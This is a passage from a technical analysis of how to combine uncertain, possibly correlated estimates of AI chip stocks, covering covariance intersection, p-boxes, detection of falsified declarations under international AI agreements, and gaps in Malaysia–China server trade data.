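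*1 ÷ V = 1 ÷ (U₁ ÷ ω + I₁) + 1 ÷ (U₂ ÷ (1 − ω) + I₂)*

This fits chip counts well when the analyst can identify at least one piece of work that the estimates don't share. For example, a count based on satellite images has measurement errors that a revenue-based count can't share, but both may rely on the same report about the mix of chip types. The result in the table is the same as for a known correlation of 0.6 because, in the worst case, the parts whose correlation is unknown are the same error.

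The second row requires only an upper limit on the correlation. For analysts A and B, a limit of 0.3 would reduce the half-width from 0.25 to 0.24 million chips, and a limit of 0.5 or more would not reduce it. The limit has to come from knowledge of the sources, since it can't be inferred from the two published numbers.

Inverse covariance intersection, a method from Noack, Sijs and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, is designed for estimates that contain the same unknown piece of information. It adds up the information in both estimates and subtracts the most that they could have in common:

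*1 ÷ V = 1 ÷ V₁ + 1 ÷ V₂ − 1 ÷ [ωV₁ + (1 − ω)V₂]*

For the Hopper and Blackwell counts, this method gives variances of 1.18, compared with 1.6 under covariance intersection and 0.8 if the errors are assumed independent. When both estimates are of a single number, the method again gives no improvement over the more precise one, because the less precise estimate might contain only shared information. The method suits two analysts who each combined their own evidence with the same third report, provided that both weighted the report correctly. It is less suited to an error in the chip price, because that adds the same error to both counts, which is closer to the "common noise" that Ajgl and Straka study.

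Another option is to treat the correlation as random. In a separate paper, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues analyze a model in which every possible correlation is equally likely. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the correlation averages zero, so the average variance for given weights is the same as for independent errors. That is too optimistic for chip counts, whose errors are more often positively correlated. A range from 0 to 1 would give the two counts in the table a half-width of 17.3%. This figure averages over possible correlations, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for the actual one.

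### Estimates that contradict each other

Covariance intersection assumes that both stated errors are sound. If two estimates are much further apart than their errors allow, at least one of them is wrong, and the analyst may not know which. Bochardt and Uhlmann describe a rule for this case, called covariance union. For a single quantity, the analyst looks for a central value *u* with the smallest variance *U* that satisfies both

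*U ≥ V₁ + (u − x₁)²*

*U ≥ V₂ + (u − x₂)²*

If the first estimate is sound, moving its center from *x₁* to *u* adds an error of *u − x₁*, and the first condition makes *U* large enough to cover it. The second condition does the same for the second estimate. The result is therefore valid whichever estimate is sound.

For example, Bloomberg reported a 2025 output of about 300,000 Huawei 910C chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000. Suppose their standard deviations are 30,000 and 60,000. The gap between the estimates is then 5.3 times its standard deviation if the errors are independent, and still 3.9 times if they are as negatively correlated as possible. Covariance intersection would keep Bloomberg's 300,000 because its standard deviation is smaller. Covariance union gives 480,000 with a standard deviation of 183,000.

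The second answer reflects the conflict more accurately, but neither source supports its central value. An analyst who can report two scenarios should probably do so, and use the union only where a model needs a single input. The analyst also has to decide when a gap counts as a contradiction. Bochardt and Uhlmann note that some threshold is unavoidable, because a rare large error can look just like a faulty source.

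### Bounds on whole distributions

Covariance intersection guarantees an upper limit on the variance, which must still be converted into a 90% interval. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval of 3.16 standard deviations on each side, almost twice as wide as the interval for normal errors.

An analyst who knows each distribution but not how they depend on each other can use the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, named after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding. If one event has probability *u* and another has probability *v*, then

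*max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(u, v)*

The chance that two chip prices are both in their lowest 5% is between 0 and 5%. It would be 0.25% if the prices were independent, and it is between 0.7% and 3.5% under the copulas compared earlier. If an analyst gives an 80% chance that China's imports are below some level and a 70% chance that its domestic production is below another, the chance of both is between 50% and 70%.

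These bounds also limit the distribution of a sum. A total *X + Y* is certainly no more than *z* if *X* is at most *x* and *Y* is at most *z − x*, so for every choice of *x*,

*P(X + Y ≤ z) ≥ P(X ≤ x) + P(Y ≤ z − x) − 1*

The analyst uses the *x* that makes the right side largest, and a similar formula gives an upper limit. Repeating this for every *z* produces two curves that enclose all possible distributions of the total. The pair is called a probability box, or p-box.

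Suppose two companies each have 1 million chips, with normal errors and half-widths of 200,000. The 90% interval for their total depends on the assumption about dependence:

| Dependence between the two errors | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.72–2.28 million |
| Fully correlated | 1.60–2.40 million |
| Unknown (outer limits of the p-box) | 1.52–2.48 million |

The last interval is wider than the one for full correlation, even though many analysts take full correlation to be the worst case. To put an upper bound on the total's 95th percentile, the analyst has to add the 97.5th percentiles of the two counts, because the counts may exceed those percentiles on different occasions. The worst case arises when both counts are in their highest 5% together, but the very highest values of one coincide with only moderately high values of the other. At the other extreme, the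 errors might cancel completely and the total might be exactly 2 million. The p-box includes both possibilities but can't be used to tell which is more likely.

P-boxes also work for products and ratios after taking logarithms, so an analyst could apply them to revenue and price. They can also enclose two rival distributions for the same quantity, much as covariance union does for variances. An analyst can total many entries by adding them one at a time. The resulting limits are valid but may be much wider than necessary.

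### The cost of the guarantee

The main objection to covariance intersection is that it is too pessimistic. Two chip counts almost never have exactly the same error, so each contains some independent information, which the rule ignores. Leonardos and Daniilidis cite several studies that found its results too conservative, and they give an example. An analyst has variances of 5 for two quantities and receives a new estimate of the first one only, with a variance of 1. Covariance intersection gives variances of 3 and 6. The variance of the second quantity rises from 5 to 6, although the analyst has no reason to be less certain about it.

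The optimality proofs show that the interval cannot be narrowed without an assumption about the correlation, which the analyst should state and defend. Graf describes the gap between the two results as the precision lost by not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure it.

For chip counts, the strength of the objection depends on the sources. Averaging ten revenue-based counts with a correlation of 0.6 would lower the half-width only from 20% to 16.0%, so covariance intersection gives up little precision when the counts are similar. It gives up more when one count uses different evidence. A count based on data center power, with a half-width of 30%, would reduce a 20% half-width to 16.6% if it were independent, but covariance intersection would ignore it. Split covariance intersection is better there because the analyst can identify the independent part of the error. Plain covariance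 intersection is most useful as an outer limit, reported next to the result for independent errors so that readers can see how much depends on assuming independence.

The guarantee also covers only unknown correlation, not understated errors. If both analysts state half the true standard deviation, the combined standard deviation can also be half its true value. For single counts, the rule favors overconfidence because it keeps whichever estimate has the smallest stated error. Suppose that in January 2026 a second analyst had estimated Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 1.6 million, uncertain by a factor of two. If Epoch's estimate of 2.5 million had its typical uncertainty factor of 1.5, the rule would have kept it and discarded the figure closer to the 1.4 million Amazon disclosed in February.

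Engineers deal with this by deliberately overstating the errors of their inputs, according to Bochardt and Uhlmann. Epoch widens some price ranges, which has a similar effect. An analyst can also allow for bias this way, because the inequality behind the rule holds for the average squared error from any cause. If a source may be 15% too high, the analyst can add the square of 15% to its relative variance before combining the estimates. This requires some idea of how large the bias could be, and a source that shifts its figures on purpose can also understate its error.

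## When a party to an agreement controls the source data

Suppose two countries agree to limit their AI chip stocks, and each declares how many chips it has. Each country's inspectors check the other's declaration against their own estimate, but the other government could gain from a wrong number and may control some of the records the inspectors use. A falsified record creates a shared error because it affects every estimate that uses it. The inspectors can't judge the likely size of that error from price ranges or past revisions, as they could with an honest mistake.

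### Accidental and deliberate errors

An honest mistake about the price of an H100 can make a chip count too high or too low, and the spread of reported prices gives some idea of how large the mistake is. The mistake doesn't grow when more depends on the count.

A deliberate error has no natural distribution, because the party reporting the data chooses it. Its direction is often predictable, since a country gains from understating its stock if the agreement sets a fixed limit, but from overstating it if future quotas will be proportional to current stocks. The error probably grows with the stakes, so accurate figures from before an agreement are weak evidence that later ones will be accurate.

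A party can also use published uncertainty to choose what it declares. If inspectors announce a 90% interval of 0.8 to 1.2 million chips, a declaration of 0.85 million falls inside it whether the party has 0.85 million chips or 1.1 million. Widening the interval leaves room for a larger understatement.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A power plant with two emergency generators should rarely lose both, but a single flood can stop them at the same time. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Their beta-factor model, which dates from nuclear safety work in the 1970s, divides each component's failure probability *p* into two parts. A fraction *β* comes from causes that disable all the components together, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. For *n* components,

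*probability that all fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ*

In a chip count, the components are the separate checks on a declaration, and a check fails if it misses a false declaration. The table shows the chance that every check fails when each has a 10% chance of failing.

| Number of checks | *β* = 0 | *β* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

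With *β* = 0.2, additional checks can never bring the chance below 2%. Engineers estimate *β* from records of past failures, but inspectors can't do the same for deliberate errors. Unlike a flood that happens to reach both generators, a party that wants to mislead inspectors has a reason to interfere with exactly the records that their checks share. If all the checks use records that the party controls, the safe assumption is *β* = 1, which makes five checks no better than one. Engineers reduce common-cause failures by using different kinds of equipment in different places, and inspectors can similarly look for counts with different root sources.

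### The breakdown point

In statistics, a method's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of its inputs that, if wrong, can move the result any distance from the truth. A single bad input can do this to a mean, while a median withstands bad inputs as long as they make up less than half of the total.

This protection depends on what the analyst counts as an input. Suppose a country has 1 million chips but declares 800,000, and analysts publish nine estimates of its stock, five of which come from the country's own records.

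| Root source | Published estimates (millions) | One value per root source |
|---|---|---|
| The country's records | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trading partners' customs records | 0.97, 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Power data | 1.05, 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The median of the nine estimates is 0.82 million because more than half of them come from the country's records. If the analyst first reduces each root source to one value, the median is 1.00 million, and further estimates from the country's records would not change it. In general, if a party controls *k* root sources, using the median requires at least *k* + 1 root sources outside the party's control.

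Even then the party has some influence. With one controlled source and two outside ones, a very low declaration makes the median equal to the lower of the two outside values. If each of those has a standard deviation of 10%, the lower one averages 5.6% below the truth. Weighting by stated precision can be much worse than taking the median. A government's declaration may list every chip and so appear almost exact. Both the inverse-variance average and covariance intersection would then give it almost all the weight.

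### The chance of detecting a false declaration

Suppose a party understates its stock by 20%. An inspector estimates the stock separately, and the difference between the estimate and the declaration has a standard error of 10% of the true stock. The inspector raises an alarm if the declaration is below the estimate by more than 1.645 standard errors, or 16.4% of the true stock. This is a one-sided 5% test, so an honest party would trigger the alarm 5% of the time. The 20% understatement makes the expected difference two standard errors, so the test detects it 64% of the time.

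The inspector's estimate may also use some of the false data. If it inherits a fraction *h* of the party's understatement *b*, and *s* is the standard error of the difference,

*chance of detection = Φ[(1 − h) × b ÷ s − 1.645]*

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For *b* = 20% and *s* = 10%, this gives:

| Fraction of the false data inherited | Expected difference | Chance of detection |
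|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 64% |
| 25% | 15% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% |
| 80% | 4% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% |

At 80%, the inspector is only about twice as likely to raise an alarm as it would be if the party were honest. Shared data may also reduce the standard error, because honest mistakes in the shared records cancel in the difference. If the standard error fell to 5%, the chance of detection would rise to 20%.

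Adding more estimates that rely on the party's data helps little. Suppose ten inspectors each base 80% of their estimate on the false data, all the random error in the comparison comes from their estimates, and their errors are independent. Averaging their estimates would detect the understatement 35% of the time, compared with 64% for one inspector who used none of the party's data.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but detects fewer understatements. If ten honest parties declare their stocks every quarter, a 5% test will produce an average of two false alarms a year. A 1% test will average one every two and a half years, but it lowers the chance of detecting the 20% understatement from 64% to 37%. An alarm is therefore a better reason to inspect a party more closely than to accuse it.

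Inspectors can avoid part of the problem by choosing sites at random. If 10% of a country's declared sites have wrong chip counts, a random sample of 22 sites has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The party can't adjust its figures to the sample if it doesn't know which sites the inspectors will visit. Nuclear inspectors make a similar check when they measure some material themselves and test the differences between their results and the plant operator's. However, a random sample can't include sites that the inspectors don't know about.

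### Reporting a bound on bias

A comparison that raises no alarm still limits how much a party can have understated its stock. If the declaration is lower than the inspector's estimate by *d*, the upper 95% limit is

*largest understatement = (d + 1.645s) ÷ (1 − h)*

When *s* = 10% and the comparison shows no difference, the limit is 16% if the inspector used none of the party's data, 33% if the inspector's estimate inherits half of the false data, and 82% if it inherits four fifths. If the estimate comes entirely from the party's records, the comparison sets no limit.

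An analyst can report this possible bias separately from the random error. Suppose an inspector estimates 1 million chips with a standard error of 10%, and the estimate would inherit 80% of any understatement. Suppose also that foreign suppliers' sales of memory rule out an understatement of more than 20%. The estimate could then be up to 16% too low (80% of 20%), and the report might contain these lines:

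| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.00 million |
| 90% interval for random error | 0.84–1.16 million |
| Largest plausible understatement in the party's records | 20% |
| Central estimate with the largest bias | 1.19 million |
| Upper end of the interval with the largest bias | 1.38 million |

The range from 0.84 to 1.38 million has at least a 90% chance of containing the true stock, whatever bias the party introduced within the 20% limit. Treating the bias as another random error and adding the squares would give an upper end of only about 1.25 million. That calculation assumes that the bias is as likely to be upward as downward and is usually well below its limit, and neither assumption is reasonable when an interested party chose the figure.

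The analyst can also calculate how large the bias would have to be to change a decision. If the agreement allows 1.25 million chips, the central estimate reaches that limit only if the party's records are 25% too low. Readers can then consider whether outside evidence rules out an understatement that large, without having to agree on how likely the party is to cheat.

### Who controls which chip data

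The table lists data that different organizations could control, and outside sources that an inspector could compare with them.

| Organization | Data it could control | Outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| State that imports its chips | Its customs records, stock declarations and utility records | Exporters' customs records, chip designers' sales, satellite images |
| State with its own chip industry | The same, plus domestic production and sales figures | Foreign equipment and memory suppliers, satellite images, inspections |
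| Chip designer | Unit sales, revenue by product, customers' shares | Foundry and memory makers' records, buyers' capital spending |
| Foundry | Wafer output, packaging capacity | Equipment makers' deliveries, chip designers' purchases |

Nvidia's statements influence Epoch AI's estimates of how much of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but Epoch can also check the estimates for Microsoft and Meta against the capital spending those companies report. A rough model of that spending attributes about 18% of the 2025 revenue to Microsoft and 11% to Meta, compared with the 21% and 13% that Epoch uses. The check is only partly independent for Meta, because Epoch had already raised Meta's share to fit the company's capital spending.

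Whether two sources are independent also depends on who the parties are. In an agreement between the United States and China, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta would all be under US jurisdiction. A cautious Chinese inspector might treat them as one root source, and an American inspector might do the same with Huawei, Cambricon and China's customs service. This is a worst case, since many organizations would have to alter their records consistently, and the companies among them have auditors and shareholders. Estimates from abroad may also be under a party's control. Some published Huawei estimates, for example, come from unnamed people describing the company's plans.

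Suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment are useful sources of data because many are in third countries. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, is Dutch. Their sales data can put an upper limit on how many chips a country could have made, but that limit is less reliable once the country produces its own memory and equipment.

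A government can't alter a foreign satellite's images of a data center, but it may control the permits, utility records and owners' statements that analysts use to interpret those images.

Investigations can add a lower limit on the number of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents and trade data. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Epoch AI tries to estimate the whole volume using evidence from both ends of the smuggling route. Its median estimate through 2025 is 530,000 H100e based on chips leaving legitimate channels, and 700,000 based on resellers in China. Few people could distort both kinds of evidence. But the top of each 90% interval is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the medians could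 be this close even if one estimate were badly wrong.

### The gap in Malaysian trade data

Trade data can be a good outside source because the exporting and importing countries keep separate records of the same shipments. In a comparison Epoch AI published in September 2026, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

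If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would be a substantial part of China's supply. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, the gap would amount to 180,000 H100e, or 27% of Epoch's median estimate of all smuggling. Adding the 180,000 to that median would double-count chips, because the median is already an estimate of all smuggled chips, including any that went through Malaysia.

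There are also innocent explanations. UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, lists several reasons why two countries' figures may differ:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. Even if these added 10%, Malaysia's figure would rise only to $0.66 billion.
- Goods can leave one country in December and arrive in another in January, or spend months in a customs warehouse. This matters less over two years than over one quarter.
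- The two countries may classify the same goods differently. If Malaysia recorded some servers as computer parts, for example, they would be missing from its server exports.
- Goods may pass through a third country. Importers should record the country of origin, while exporters should record the last known destination.

Trade through third countries could explain the whole gap. If a company assembles servers in Malaysia and sells them through Hong Kong, China should record imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia may record exports to Hong Kong. Recording imports by country of origin can also produce a gap in the opposite direction. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) describes a $10.2 billion gap in semiconductor trade between the United States and Mexico in 2024. When the United States resold imported chips to Mexico, it recorded them as exports to Mexico, but Mexico attributed them to the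 countries that made them. Servers made in Taiwan and re-exported from Malaysia should similarly appear in China's data as Taiwanese. The innocent explanation is therefore most plausible for servers assembled in Malaysia.

Large gaps in Malaysia's trade data also existed long before the chip controls. Wan Hasan, Ahmad Zuhkhori and colleagues found in *Asymmetry Analysis of International Merchandise Trade Statistics for Malaysia* that China recorded $50.4 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2010, twice the $25.1 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded. If a factor of two were normal for servers, it would explain $0.6 billion of the $3.2 billion gap. But gaps for single products can be much larger than for total trade. For Malaysia's exports of computer parts to Vietnam, the discrepancy was 167% on a scale that apparently ends at 200%, which would mean that one country's figure was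 about eleven times the other's.

An analyst could test these explanations by making the same comparison for ordinary computers, which nobody needs to smuggle. If China's figure is also about six times Malaysia's for those, the server gap is poor evidence of smuggling. Records from Hong Kong and Singapore could show how many Malaysian servers reached China through them. However, the OECD reports that only about 30% of countries publish the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20% also publish the origin. The OECD's dataset combines exporters' and importers' figures into one balanced value, which hides the disagreement between them and may include part of a false entry, so an inspector needs the original figures.

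China's higher figure is fairly credible because Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of these chips, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. An agreement that limited China's chip stock would give the government a reason to understate imports, which would make its customs data less reliable.

Malaysian records can be wrong too. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 30 falsely declared servers at the country's main airport on October 15. They had seized another 72 in June. These cases show that smugglers have used the route, but the October shipment was worth only 0.4% of the gap. A deputy minister has since said that Malaysia will review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*,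 2026).

Neither Malaysia nor China controls Taiwan's export records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. An analyst could compare these deliveries with the servers found in Malaysian data centers plus Malaysia's recorded exports to see how many are unaccounted for. But "computer systems" includes more than AI servers, and buyers may have been stocking up before new US export rules.

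### Proposals that rely on chip counts

Several proposals for verifying international AI agreements depend on knowing how many chips exist and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes establishing an initial count by combining self-reports with physical inspections, or by monitoring the factories that make the chips. Cameras or tamper-resistant devices on the chips would then confirm that the chips have not moved. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow, while secret data centers may be hard to detect and could train a model together.

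The plan requires a supply chain without smuggling and an initial count that doesn't depend on the party's word alone. Factory monitoring could provide such a count for new chips, but it can't count chips that left the factory before monitoring began. Any chip missing from the initial count might never be monitored.

An incomplete count also weakens what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which operators would document what their chips had been doing and argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips and accounts for 95% of their time, leaving unexplained time equivalent to 50,000 chips. If the declaration omitted 20% of the country's chips, the country has another 250,000, and the unexplained total is 300,000, six times as many.

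*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have national authorities compare declared clusters with several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors. It argues that even secret government projects have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. The comparison assumes that the sellers are independent of the government being inspected, which is more plausible for a country that imports its chips than for the United States or China. International inspectors would also have to get the records directly from the sellers or from another country, because if the inspected government supplies them, both the records and the declaration come from that government.

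Even honestly kept sales records can list the wrong owner. In the Supermicro case, the company's records would have shown sales to an intermediary, which prosecutors say passed servers on to China. Such records can be right about the number of chips worldwide but understate one country's stock. The proposal therefore also includes inspections and remote sensing as independent validation of declared facilities. Remote sensing can also help find undeclared sites, since a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Smaller sites are harder to find this way.

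Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs. An employee who has seen how many servers a site contains can be a root source outside the government's control, though inspectors would struggle to assign a standard error to that person's testimony.
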